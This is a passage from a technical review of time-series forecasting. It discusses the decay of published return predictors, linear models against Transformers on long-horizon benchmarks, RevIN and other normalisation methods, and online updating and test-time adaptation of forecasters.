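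These percentages, however, describe differences between strategies, not the average loss. If trading had cut every strategy's return by a third, it would explain none of the differences. Falck and colleagues accept that the year of publication is also hard to interpret, because recent researchers may have searched harder for significant results and recent traders may have copied them faster. The evidence does show that overfitting partly determines which patterns fail, and a flexible network is at least as exposed to overfitting as a complicated formula.

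### Factors that replicate can still decay

Some researchers have claimed that most published return patterns were never real. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35% of the factors they tested (portfolios built on predictors like those above) had a statistically significant return. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, raised the figure to 82.4% with 153 factors. Using a longer sample, more factors and a different portfolio construction raised it to 55.6%, and excluding factors that the original studies had not found significant raised it to 61.3%. The largest increase came from subtracting the part of each return due to exposure to the overall market.

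A standard correction for testing many factors lowered the replication rate to 75.6%. Jensen and colleagues prefer a model that estimates all the factors together, so that evidence for one factor also informs the estimates of similar ones. This model brings the rate back to 82.4%, and the rate was the same when they combined data from 93 countries. Most of the original findings came from US data, so their success in other countries is strong evidence that they were not due to luck. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar strategies.

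Predictors can replicate at a high rate even after their returns have decayed heavily, because a test on the whole history averages the strong years with the weak ones. The typical predictor in McLean and Pontiff's collection had a t-statistic of about 3.5 in its original sample. If its return then declines by the average amounts they report for the later periods, the t-statistic for the entire history is about 3.7, slightly higher than before, although the predictor has lost more than half of its return.

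Jensen and colleagues expect some decline in any case, because the best estimate of a factor's return lies between zero and its past average. They found that the actual decline was somewhat larger than expected, and that either trading or data mining could explain the excess. They also cite Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller, who found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Traders may have acted mainly on US shares, but luck would also have inflated mainly US returns, because researchers had searched US data.

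Forecasts of the whole market's return have a much weaker record than forecasts of which shares will do better. Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov retested 46 variables that researchers had proposed for predicting the market's return above the short-term interest rate, and many did not hold up, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Chen and Zimmermann also suspect that luck plays a much larger role in this area, though they have only two studies to go on.

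### Detection time against lifetime

A pattern is useful only if it lasts longer than it takes to learn. A pattern that explains 0.5% of the variation in a single monthly series takes about 800 months to distinguish from chance. Published predictors of relative returns are easier to detect, because each portfolio holds many shares and much of the noise cancels out. The average return and t-statistic from McLean and Pontiff give roughly the following detection times.

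| What the forecaster is trying to establish | Months of new data |
|---|---|
| A market-wide pattern with an R² of 0.5% exists | 800 |
| A typical published predictor works at its original strength | 100 |
| The same predictor still works after publication | 500 |
| Its return has fallen to the level after publication | 340 |

The mechanical ratios worked for decades, far longer than the eight or so years needed to detect a typical predictor, so a model that ranks shares had time to learn them. But confirming from a predictor's own record that it had weakened would take about 28 years.

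Market-wide patterns seem to last only a few years. Timmermann tested eleven forecasting methods, including autoregressions and two small neural networks, on monthly US returns from 1970 to 2005. None consistently beat the average of past returns. An autoregression with added economic factors beat that average in 1974–76 and 1983–87, and one of the networks beat it in 1982–85. *Pockets of Predictability* (Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann, 2021) reports that many standard predictors also work only for short periods, between long stretches with little or no predictability.

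Short periods of success also occur by luck. For example, a useless forecast that varies a tenth as much as returns has an average R² of −1% over 36 months, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, so its R² will exceed 2% in nearly one window out of five. Timmermann himself warns that a method quick enough to catch brief patterns will also raise false alarms. Even so, he found some benefit in a cautious rule that used the average of past returns unless some model had recently done well. The rule beat the average alone in most of the settings he tried.

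Solving the sample-size formula for the strength of a pattern shows that a forecaster can learn it within $L$ months only if it explains at least about $4/L$ of the variation in returns. For a pattern that lasts five years, that is 6.7%, more than 13 times the 0.5% that would already be useful. Other investors would also notice such a strong pattern quickly, and their trading would shorten its life. Weak patterns may last longer because they are hard to detect, but the forecaster cannot detect them either.

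Daily data provide more observations than monthly data, but the patterns in them are usually weaker. Timmermann explains that a trader can exploit a daily pattern many more times a year than a monthly one, so competition should leave less of it.

### Regularities that can survive

Competition removes profits, so a pattern can last if nobody can make money from it. Suppose dealers buy a share at 99.99 and sell it at 100.01. The recorded price moves between the two as sellers and buyers arrive, so after a trade at 100.01 the next price is 0.01 lower on average. A network can learn this from recent prices and score well, but a trader acting on it has to sell at 99.99 and buy back at 100.01, losing 0.02. Timmermann suspects that effects like this account for much of the reversal in returns over very short periods.

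Trading costs also help larger patterns persist. *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* examines deep-learning strategies for US shares. Much of their profit came from hard-to-trade shares and volatile periods. Profits shrank when the researchers excluded very small or distressed companies, and shrank again when they deducted reasonable trading costs.

Returns that compensate investors for risk should also last, because publication gives investors no reason to stop demanding that compensation. But these returns are hard to identify. Chen and colleagues found that predictors originally attributed to risk did no better after the sample period than the mechanical ratios. Either the original researchers had mistaken pricing errors for compensation for risk, or the risks had changed.

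Observations are not scarce in high-frequency data. If a model needs 800 independent examples to learn a pattern that explains 0.5% of the variation in ten-second returns, it can collect them in a little over two hours of trading. It can therefore learn the pattern, and relearn it after a change, even if the pattern lasts only a week. The remaining obstacles are speed and trading costs, since the expected gain per trade is often smaller than the gap between the buying and selling price.

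Funding spreads, the gaps between the rates on short-term loans and a reference rate such as the central bank's, tend to jump for a day or two at the end of each quarter. Some banks cut their lending because regulators measure their balance sheets on that date. Traders cannot easily remove the jump, because the banks that could profit by lending more are the ones under pressure to lend less. A decade has only 40 quarter-ends, but the jumps can be large compared with ordinary daily movements, so a model needs far fewer examples to learn them than to predict share returns.

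Quarter-end dates are known in advance, so a simple model with a calendar can anticipate the jump. A network given only the last 96 trading days has seen only one earlier quarter-end when the next arrives, which is little evidence for a forecast. The pattern also depends on how regulators measure bank balance sheets. If they began to use an average over the whole quarter, banks would have much less reason to cut lending on the last day, and a model trained on the old data would keep forecasting a jump.

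## Does a Transformer learn more from a series' past than a linear model?

A network can forecast a quarter-end jump, or any other pattern, only if it extracts the pattern from its input window. Researchers have mostly studied how well Transformers do this on electricity use, road traffic and weather rather than on markets. Between 2019 and 2022 they published several Transformers designed to forecast hundreds of steps ahead, including Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, and the reported errors kept falling. Then *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that a single layer of weights forecast more accurately than these networks.

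### One layer of weights

The linear model forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of the last $L$ values:

$$\hat{x}_{t+h}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}w_{h,j}\,x_{t-L+j}$$

The model has a separate set of weights for each step ahead $h$, shared by all the variables in a dataset. It is therefore a pooled autoregression, fitted directly for each horizon. Earlier papers had compared Transformers with models that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in, which lets errors accumulate. Zeng and colleagues suspected that much of the Transformers' reported advantage came from this difference in procedure.

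They also tested two variants of the plain linear layer. DLinear splits the window into a 25-step moving average and a remainder, applies separate weights to each, and adds the results. A moving average is a weighted sum, so DLinear can represent exactly the same forecasts as the plain layer, and only its training differs. NLinear subtracts the window's last value before applying the weights and then adds it back, so a shift in level carries over into the forecast. For a window of 96 values and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 weights, compared with 20.7 million for FEDformer.

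The nine datasets cover the electricity use of 321 customers, readings from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, 21 weather measurements in Germany, weekly cases of flu-like illness in the United States, the exchange rates of eight countries, and two electrical transformers, each recorded at two frequencies. The forecasts ran up to 720 steps ahead, or 60 weeks for flu. The best linear variant beat FEDformer, usually the strongest Transformer, on every dataset at every horizon. Its squared error was 17% to 27% lower on electricity use, 26% to 30% lower on traffic and 34% to 46% lower on exchange rates. On ETTh1, the hourly record of one electrical transformer, the difference was between less than 1% and 13%.

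The table gives the mean squared error on rescaled data, averaged over the four horizons for each dataset.

| | Repeat last value | FEDformer | DLinear | NLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1.612 | 0.214 | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Road traffic | 2.770 | 0.610 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Weather | 0.353 | 0.309 | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| Flu | 6.546 | 2.847 | 2.169 | 1.731 |
| ETTh1 | 1.321 | 0.440 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
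| Exchange rates | 0.344 | 0.519 | 0.297 | 0.408 |

On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every Transformer tested. DLinear tied with this baseline at 96 and 336 days. Its advantage over the baseline came mostly from the 720-day horizon, and the record contains only ten non-overlapping stretches of that length.

### Order, cycles and window length

Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the values in each input window. On exchange rates, this raised the plain linear model's error by 27% but changed the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer by only about 0.1%. Shuffling hides which value came last, so these networks cannot have been relying on that value, the only one that helps forecast a random walk.

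The Transformers' forecasts may have depended on something like the average of the window. For a random walk, forecasting with the average of the last 96 values adds about 31.5 times the variance of one shock to the squared error. The best forecast's squared error over the next 96 steps averages 48.5 times that variance, so using the window's average raises the error by about 65%. FEDformer's error at this horizon was 83% higher than that of repeating the last value. On ETTh1, which has clearer cycles, shuffling the input values raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so the network did use their order there.

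In the main comparison, the linear models had a window of 336 values and the Transformers had only 96. When both had 96, FEDformer was slightly better than the plain linear model on ETTh1, with an error of 0.376 against 0.400 at the shortest horizon. The researchers defended the unequal windows by saying that longer ones helped the linear models but not the Transformers.

Much of the benefit of a long window comes from capturing cycles. *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) traces the success of linear models to their ability to learn periodic patterns. If traffic at 8 a.m. on a Monday resembles traffic at the same time a week earlier, a linear model can forecast it well by putting a weight of 1 on the value from 168 hours before. A 96-hour window does not reach back that far, but a 336-hour window covers two weeks. In the artificial data of Janssen and colleagues, errors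 rose sharply when the window was shorter than a full seasonal cycle. Linear models generally struggle when a series has no regular cycle or when the variables have different periods.

### Two redesigned Transformers

In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argued that a single value carries too little meaning for attention to work on. Their model, PatchTST, splits a window of 336 values into 42 overlapping patches of 16 and applies attention to the patches. Like the linear models, it processes each variable separately with shared weights. Its accuracy improved with longer windows. On traffic at the shortest horizon, the error fell from 0.477 with 96 hours to 0.401 with 192 and 0.367 with 336. The first extension, which brought a full week into the window, reduced the error more than the second, longer one.

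With the same window as DLinear, PatchTST had an average error 9% lower on traffic, 7% lower on weather and 3% lower on electricity use. The gap was largest on flu (29%) and on ETTh2, the second electrical transformer (23%), but DLinear was a weak baseline on those two datasets. Compared with NLinear, PatchTST's error was only 11% lower on flu and 4% lower on ETTh2.

*iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to compare variables with one another and no longer applies it across time. The network turns each variable's whole window into one unit, and ordinary layers, including linear ones, process that variable's past. This design is consistent with the criticism that attention is poorly suited to the order of values in time.

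When every model had a window of 96 values, iTransformer's average error was 0.428 on traffic and 0.178 on electricity use, against 0.625 and 0.212 for DLinear. But in earlier tests by Zeng and colleagues, DLinear scored 0.434 and 0.166 with a window of 336, which covers the weekly cycle. The longer window therefore closes nearly all of the gap on traffic and reverses the one on electricity use. This does not show that the two models are equal, because iTransformer might also improve with a longer window. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticises the common practice of giving every model the same window, usually 96 values, because it makes such comparisons unfair.

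### Tuning every model equally

A fairer test tunes each model separately. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) did this on 14 datasets for DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and two newer networks, TimeMixer and TimeXer. They searched over window lengths from 96 to 512, network size, depth and learning rate, and chose the settings with the lowest error on a validation set (data not used for training or the final test). They trained over 3,500 networks in total.

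The five models' average ranks by squared error ran from 2.93 to 3.21, with DLinear last. If the models were equally good, each would average 3. Tuning alone lowered DLinear's error on weather data at the shortest horizon by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, which is a larger improvement than many new designs make over their predecessors.

The winner also depended on which results went into the average. iTransformer's large lead, an average error of 0.57 against 0.71 to 0.80 for DLinear, PatchTST and TimeXer, came from a single medical dataset. Without that dataset, the four models scored between 0.48 and 0.51. On a subset of six datasets, the winner was TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer, depending on which horizon was left out.

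Brigato and colleagues built a hybrid of PatchTST and iTransformer that had the best average rank of all six models. A Friedman test of whether the differences in rank were larger than chance would produce gave a p-value of 0.95, so equally good models would show differences at least this large 95% of the time. With only 14 datasets, the test could miss a small real advantage, but it does rule out one design being clearly better everywhere. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, with eight models and about 5,000 networks.

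*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a 2026 position paper, argues that choices usually treated as details, such as whether a model is global or local, can affect accuracy more than the type of layer used to process the sequence.

### What attention loses on an autoregression

*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* offers a theoretical reason for the linear models' success. It assumes that the data follow a stationary autoregression and analyses linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to study. Attention compares the latest stretch of the window with each earlier stretch and weights what came after each earlier stretch by its similarity to the latest one. Linear attention uses these similarities directly, without the standard step of converting them into positive weights that add up to 1.

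For an AR(1) around zero, one layer of linear attention produces a forecast of the form

$$\hat{x}_{n+1}=\Bigl(a\,\overline{x_i^2}+b\,\overline{x_i x_{i+1}}+c\,\overline{x_{i+1}^2}\Bigr)\,x_n$$

The bars denote averages over neighbouring pairs in the window, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are learned in training. The best possible forecast is $\phi x_n$, so the bracket should always equal $\phi$. A linear model makes this forecast with one fixed weight. In linear attention, the bracket varies from window to window because each average covers a limited number of values, and no choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ keeps it constant. Every departure from $\phi$ adds error, so linear attention does strictly worse than the best linear predictor.

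For a stationary series with variance $V$, the averages converge as the window grows, and the middle one approaches $\phi V$. Setting $b=1/V$ and the other two weights to zero therefore makes the bracket approach $\phi$. The paper proves the same result for any number of lags and shows that the gap shrinks no faster than $1/n$, where $n$ is the window length. More layers can reduce the gap, but they cannot make the error lower than the linear predictor's. In simulations, longer windows and up to five layers brought the network close to least squares, but it never did better.

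No model can beat the linear predictor on such data. The new finding is that attention loses accuracy by recomputing its weight from each window. The proof leaves out the step that converts similarities into weights in standard attention and the feed-forward layers of a full Transformer, both of which could make the network more accurate on other data.

The theory also assumes a single process, which excludes any gain from pooling different series. In the earlier pool of series with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, rescaled to equal variance, a single shared weight served neither kind of series well. With $b=1$ and the other two weights at zero, the bracket would approach each series' own coefficient as the window grew. The flexibility that reduces accuracy on one stationary process is therefore an advantage on this pool. It could also help after a conditional shift, once the window contained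 enough new values, although training on one unchanging process would not reward this ability.

### Why good forecasts flatten out

*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* also considers forecasting one step at a time and feeding each forecast back into the model as if it were data. It calls this chain of thought, after the practice of having language models write out intermediate steps, which often improves their answers. In forecasting, the extra steps add no new information.

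In the earlier AR(1) example, with a mean of 100, a coefficient of 0.8 and a last value of 110, the forecast therefore approaches 100 exponentially. If the shocks have variance 1, the expected squared error $h$ steps ahead is $V(1-0.8^{2h})$, where $V=1/(1-0.64)\approx2.78$ is the variance of the series.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 108 | 106.4 | 103.3 | 101.1 | 100.1 |
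| Expected squared error | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.48 | 2.75 | 2.78 |

Even the best possible forecasts lose half of the predictable variation after about 1.5 steps, so the collapse to the mean is not a defect of Transformers. Linear attention reaches any given level of error at the same horizon as these forecasts or sooner.

Feeding forecasts back in also compounds a model's mistakes. If the model estimates the coefficient as 0.9 rather than 0.8, its five-step forecast is 105.9 instead of 103.3. A model trained directly on five-step forecasts has to estimate only one number, $0.8^5\approx0.33$, which is one reason the linear models above forecast every horizon directly.

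Because the best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, it leaves out their unpredictable ups and downs and varies less than the data:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{best forecast})+\text{expected squared error}$$

Ten steps ahead, the best forecast in the example has a standard deviation only 11% of the series' own. A future simulated from the true process would look much more realistic on a chart, but its expected squared error would be 5.5, twice that of the best forecast, because it adds its own random shocks to those of the real series.

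A nearly flat forecast can still vary too little. To check, a forecaster can regress the outcomes on the forecasts, both measured from the mean. A slope of 1 means the forecasts vary by the right amount, and a slope of 2 means they should be twice as far from the mean. When the signal is weak, the slope is hard to estimate without a lot of data. For road traffic, a flat forecast is a failure, since most of the variation comes from predictable daily and weekly cycles.

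### Capacity and change

FEDformer had about 150 times as many weights as DLinear and still did worse, so a lack of capacity does not explain the Transformers' errors on these benchmarks. More data of the same kind did not help either. When Zeng and colleagues trained FEDformer on one year of traffic data instead of the full training set of about 17 months, its error fell slightly at all four horizons. These results cover only models trained separately on each dataset, not models pretrained on far larger collections.

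The benchmarks contain much less evidence about non-stationary data. The traffic and electrical-transformer records cover two years each, the electricity data three and the weather data one. Most of these series have strong daily cycles, and records this short contain few lasting breaks to train or test models on. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the field for ranking models by average error on a fixed set of datasets and horizons, and warns that a better benchmark score may become the goal.

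Two earlier benchmark studies concluded that linear models suit data with trends and distribution shifts, while Transformers suit data with clear patterns. Brigato and colleagues tested this on exchange rates and pedestrian counts, and PatchTST beat DLinear on both. Neither the earlier studies nor Brigato and colleagues used enough datasets to settle the question. Zeng and colleagues themselves expect a one-layer model to have trouble with change points.

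Nie and colleagues left exchange rates out of their tests because, in an efficient market, the last value is the best forecast. Brigato and colleagues included them. After tuning, DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer had average errors between 0.70 and 0.78, and TimeMixer failed to converge. Repeating the last value had an error of 0.344 in the earlier tests, and Liu and colleagues had reported errors of 0.354 to 0.367 for DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer with the window fixed at 96. Other differences between the experiments may explain part of this gap, but tuning is a likely cause. It picks the settings that work best on the validation period, and for exchange rates those settings may not suit the years that follow.

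## Can normalising the data or updating the model repair the failure?

When a learned forecaster fails because the data have changed, practitioners can transform the inputs so that new data resemble the old, or keep updating the model as new values arrive. Transforming the inputs is the older remedy and handles changes of level and scale well. Updating the model could in principle handle any change, but the model has to learn from the same kind of noisy errors as in ordinary training, and from far fewer of them.

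### Why a network trained on raw levels loses a trend

The classic forecasting network passes its inputs through hidden units with a bounded response, such as the tanh function, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=50+60\tanh\!\left(\frac{y_t-50}{60}\right)$$

If the training data ran from 20 to 80, this function nearly repeats the last value. At 80 it forecasts 77.7. If the series then climbs to 200, the network forecasts 109, and its forecast can never exceed 110.

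*Stationarity and Stability of Autoregressive Neural Network Processes* (Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik, 1998) works out the general consequence for series in which each value is a network's output plus a random shock, $y_t=g(y_{t-1},\dots,y_{t-p})+\varepsilon_t$. If the hidden units are bounded and no direct linear connections run from the inputs to the output, the output stays within a fixed range. However far a shock moves the series, the next value is again an output within that range plus a new shock. The series therefore cannot drift indefinitely, and its distribution converges to a fixed one whatever the weights are. The proof also assumes that the shocks have finite average size and can take any value. Such a network can imitate a random walk over a limited stretch, as the example does between 20 and 80, but Leisch and colleagues warn that its forecasts outside the training sample will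 be poor.

Direct linear connections remove the limit. The forecast is then a weighted sum of past values plus a bounded adjustment, and the series is stationary if the weights meet the usual condition for an autoregression. With a single lag and a weight of 1, the model is a random walk with a nonlinear adjustment. Differencing the data before training amounts to fixing these weights in advance, and Leisch and colleagues recommend it. Many current networks use unbounded units, which the theorem does not cover. These networks have a similar practical problem, because the training data do not determine how they respond to levels absent from the data.

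### Four ways to treat a trend

Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, compared four inputs for small networks: the raw past values, the date alone, the values left after subtracting a fitted straight line, and the differences between successive values. They generated 100 series of 250 values from each of eight artificial processes. They trained each network on the first 200 values of a series, used the next 25 to choose its size and tested it on the last 25.

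Differencing gave the lowest errors on random walks with drift, on nonlinear trends of both kinds, and on two stationary autoregressions with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.99. Differencing adds little error to these autoregressions because their coefficients are close to 1. With a coefficient of 0.97, ignoring the pull towards the mean adds about 1.5% of the noise variance to the one-step error, slightly more than the 1% that estimating a mean and a coefficient from 200 values would add.

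Subtracting a line was clearly better than differencing only when the true trend was a straight line. Differencing does worse there because each change contains the noise from two observations. For independent noise around a line, a linear forecast from the last five changes has a squared error about 17% above the minimum.

On trends with a break, networks trained on raw values had errors almost 20% larger than networks trained on detrended or differenced data. But for several of the random-walk processes, the differences between raw, detrended and differenced data were too small to rule out chance. Qi and Zhang also forecast US gross national product, where differencing cut the root mean squared error by 22% to 25% compared with raw data, though they tested only one series over one period of 25 quarters.

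### Normalising each window

Differencing corrects for a change in level but not in scale. In 2022, Taesung Kim and colleagues proposed reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which corrects for both. *NoRIN* (2026) says nearly all modern forecasting networks use RevIN, including PatchTST and iTransformer. Some pretrained forecasters, such as TimesFM-3, also normalise and detrend their input.

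RevIN computes the mean and standard deviation of each input window, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The network forecasts on this normalised scale. RevIN then multiplies the forecast by the same standard deviation and adds the mean back. Suppose a network has learned from an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5, so its forecast is half the last value's distance from the mean:

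| | Before a jump | After a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 98, 98, 100, 102, 102 | 198, 198, 200, 202, 202 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 100 and 2 | 200 and 2 |
| Normalised window | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network's output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final forecast | 101 | 201 |

The two windows give the network identical inputs, so it needs no retraining. An autoregression that kept its old mean of 100 would forecast 151 after the jump.

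Normalising by the window's mean and standard deviation works only once every value in the window comes from after the jump. If a window of 96 values holds 48 around 100 followed by 48 around 200, its mean is 150 and its standard deviation is about 50. The last value, 200, becomes 1 after normalising, and the same rule gives a forecast of 175. A longer window takes longer to fill with values from after the jump, so the forecasts recover more slowly.

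If the level stays at 100 but the coefficient changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the best forecast after a value of 102 is 99, but the network still forecasts 101. Its expected squared error is 2.33 times the noise variance, compared with 1.33 times for always forecasting the mean. RevIN doesn't help, because the change in coefficient leaves the mean and variance of the series the same.

The changed relationship is still visible in the window after normalising, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves the correlation between successive values unchanged. A network trained on many kinds of series could therefore still recognise the new pattern from a long enough window. That ability would come from the pooled training, and normalising would only put the series on a common scale.

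### Gains and failures on benchmark data

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, trained PatchTST with different kinds of normalising and tested it on later dates and on customers or sensors absent from the training data. Standard normalising applies a single mean and standard deviation from the training set to all the data. The table gives mean squared errors for a window of 168 hours and a horizon of 24. The scales differ between rows.

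| | Standard normalising | RevIN | RevIN, with training error measured on the normalised scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

The large gain on electricity use comes partly from differences between customers. For customers in the training data, the error still fell from 20.56 to 8.52. Measuring the training error on the normalised scale helped further, probably because it stops the largest customers from dominating the fit.

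On road traffic data, RevIN raised the error by 12% to 19%, depending on the window and horizon. These data change little over time and differ little between sensors, so normalising had little to correct and removed useful information about the level. Berthelier and colleagues also found that the extra trainable scale and offset in the original RevIN made no difference.

Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, report a much worse failure. Adding RevIN to DLinear raised its error on electricity data at the shortest horizon from 13.3 to 104.0, an increase of 683%. They blame extreme outliers, which distort a window's mean and standard deviation, but their measure of outliers suggests a more specific cause. This measure, the standard deviation divided by the median distance from the median, reached about 500 million on these data. A ratio that large arises when more than half the values in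 a window are identical, as happens when missing readings have been filled in with zeros. Berthelier and colleagues removed such windows from their data, because dividing by a standard deviation near zero produces enormous values. The increase in error probably reflects how the data were prepared more than normal electricity use.

Fu and Yang also tested exchange rates. RevIN made little difference at 96 days, but at 720 days it raised the error from 0.346 to 0.842. Without RevIN, DLinear can forecast a return towards the average of the training years. RevIN leaves it with only the shape of the window, which doesn't show whether the current rate is high or low by historical standards. This may have mattered in the test period, but that period is short, so one long reversal in a few currencies could account for the result.

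### Putting back what normalising removes

Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a signal that cannot rise above a ceiling. In a tank that is full at 100, for example, the level might go from 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 to 50, but after 92, 94, 96, 98, 100 it stays at 100. The two windows are identical once normalised, so the network must make the same normalised forecast for both. If both are equally common, the best it can do is forecast 49 for the first, which is too low, and 101 for the second, which is physically impossible.

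Several methods try to keep the benefits of normalising without this loss. Non-stationary Transformers (2022) normalise the window but feed its original mean and standard deviation back into the attention layers, so the method does not carry over to models without such layers. Dish-TS (2023) trains one small network to set the level and scale for the input and another to set them for the forecast. SAN (2023) normalises short slices of the window separately and predicts the mean and standard deviation of future slices.

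In *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, Ye, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out that a cycle can speed up or slow down while the mean and variance stay the same. Their method, FAN, uses a Fourier transform to split each window into waves of different frequencies and removes the strongest ones. The number removed ranges from two for exchange rates to 30 for road traffic. A small network forecasts how the removed waves will continue, the main model forecasts what is left, and FAN adds the two forecasts.

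The table gives the average squared error of DLinear with and without each method, for a window of 96 values.

| | DLinear alone | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.265 | 0.172 | 0.149 |
| Electricity use | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| Weather | 0.270 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.249 |

RevIN made DLinear worse on all three datasets, sometimes only slightly, but it cut Informer's error on exchange rates from 0.740 to 0.238. The difference makes sense because a linear model can already follow a shift in level. If its weights add up to 1, raising every input by 100 raises the forecast by 100. RevIN gives a network this ability, as direct connections do in the theorem of Leisch and colleagues.

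FAN's average gain of 51% across four forecasters on exchange rates also comes mainly from the weak ones. DLinear's gain is about 8%, all of it from two of the four horizons. On road traffic, FAN cut DLinear's error with a 96-hour window to 0.432, about what plain DLinear had reached with a 336-hour window, so a longer window might give much of the same gain.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly found further limits. Fu and Yang tried replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. This had the best average rank of the methods they tested, although its error on exchange rates at 720 days was still 0.797. They also tried a rule that chose the method for each dataset, using RevIN wherever structural breaks seemed frequent. The rule failed badly because it chose RevIN for the electricity data, which had the highest possible score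 for breaks but was the one dataset on which RevIN was disastrous.

Berthelier and colleagues tested a different extension. If the future mean always differed from the window mean by the same number of standard deviations, a model could learn that difference once and apply it everywhere. On artificial data built this way, their method reduced the error by 15%. It did not work on real data, because the difference kept changing.

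*NoRIN* objects more generally that RevIN and its successors all rescale linearly, which can move and stretch a distribution but cannot change its shape. Returns with a long tail of crashes before normalising have the same tail afterwards. Even reshaping the distribution would not help with a changed coefficient.

In *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, Zhou, Schöner and colleagues (2026) ran a test that gives some idea of what is left to learn once level and scale are removed. For each test window, they found the ten most similar training windows by correlation, which ignores level and scale just as RevIN does, and checked whether the closest matches also had the most similar futures. For electricity use, the two rankings agreed perfectly (rank correlation 1.000). For exchange rates, the rank correlation was 0.285, which with ten ranks is indistinguishable from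 the zero expected of random walks.

### Refitting and online learning

Normalising doesn't correct for a changed relationship between the inputs and the target, so the model itself has to change. The simplest way is to refit it on a recent training window. Refitting uses the ordinary forecast error, which can be computed only once the true values arrive. For a one-step forecast, that takes one step. A network that forecasts 96 steps at once gets its first complete example 96 steps after the change, which is more than four months of daily market data.

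Updating a model involves deciding whether the change is large enough to be worth learning, as well as how long the window should be. The table compares the squared error that three choices add, as a percentage of the noise variance, when a coefficient has changed sign and 50 examples of the new relationship are available.

| | Autoregression, 0.5 to −0.5 | Weak predictor, 0.07 to −0.07 |
|---|---|---|
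| Keep the old model | 133% | 2.0% |
| Refit on the 50 new examples | 2% | 2.0% |
| Ignore the relationship | 33% | 0.5% |

When the predictor is strongly related to the target, refitting the model repairs the failure almost completely. When the relationship is weak, refitting does no better than keeping the outdated model, and dropping the predictor works better than either until about 200 new examples have arrived.

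Online learning adjusts the weights after each new observation or small batch, usually with a single gradient step. It needs no stored window, and the step size plays the role of the window's length. Suppose each observation closes 2% of the gap between a weight and its correct value on average. The model then takes about 35 observations to close half the gap after a change. Noise in each step also keeps the weight about 0.1 away from the correct value, which adds about 1% of the noise variance to the error for as long as the updates continue. This added error is small compared with the benefit of tracking a strong relationship, but it is twice the reduction in error from a predictor with a coefficient of 0.07. Smaller steps reduce the added error but slow the model's response to change.

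Some tests of online learning have also been faulty. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, Act-Now and DSOF, which found that the usual procedure could score models on values already used to update them. With a 24-hour horizon, for example, the model forecasts hours 1 to 24, the test program updates it on all 24 true values, and the model then forecasts hours 2 to 25. In real use, 23 of the 24 values used in the update would still be unknown when the model made its second forecast.

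### Test-time adaptation

A middle course is to leave the trained network alone and update only a small module attached to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, call their version TAFAS. It places one module before the frozen forecaster and another after it. Each module adds a correction to the values that pass through:

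$$x+\tanh(\alpha)\,(Wx+b)$$

The weights $W$ and $b$ start at zero, so at first the module changes nothing. The gate $\alpha$ controls how much of the correction to apply.

TAFAS updates the modules using two errors. The first is the squared error on the latest batch of forecasts whose full horizon has passed. The second is the error on the observed part of a forecast whose horizon has not yet passed, so it is available sooner. For a forecast 720 hours ahead, the full set of true values takes 30 days to arrive, but the first day's values take only one. TAFAS finds the strongest cycle in the window, waits for one full cycle, for example 24 hours, and updates the modules on the observed part. It then recalculates the forecast and replaces the steps that are still to come.

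On the electrical-transformer data ETTh1, TAFAS lowered iTransformer's error from 0.444 to 0.438 at a 96-hour horizon and from 0.786 to 0.704 at 720 hours. DLinear's error fell from 0.451 to 0.442 and from 0.700 to 0.669 at the same horizons. The gains were generally larger at long horizons, where drift has more time to build up.

### Whether the gains depend on later information

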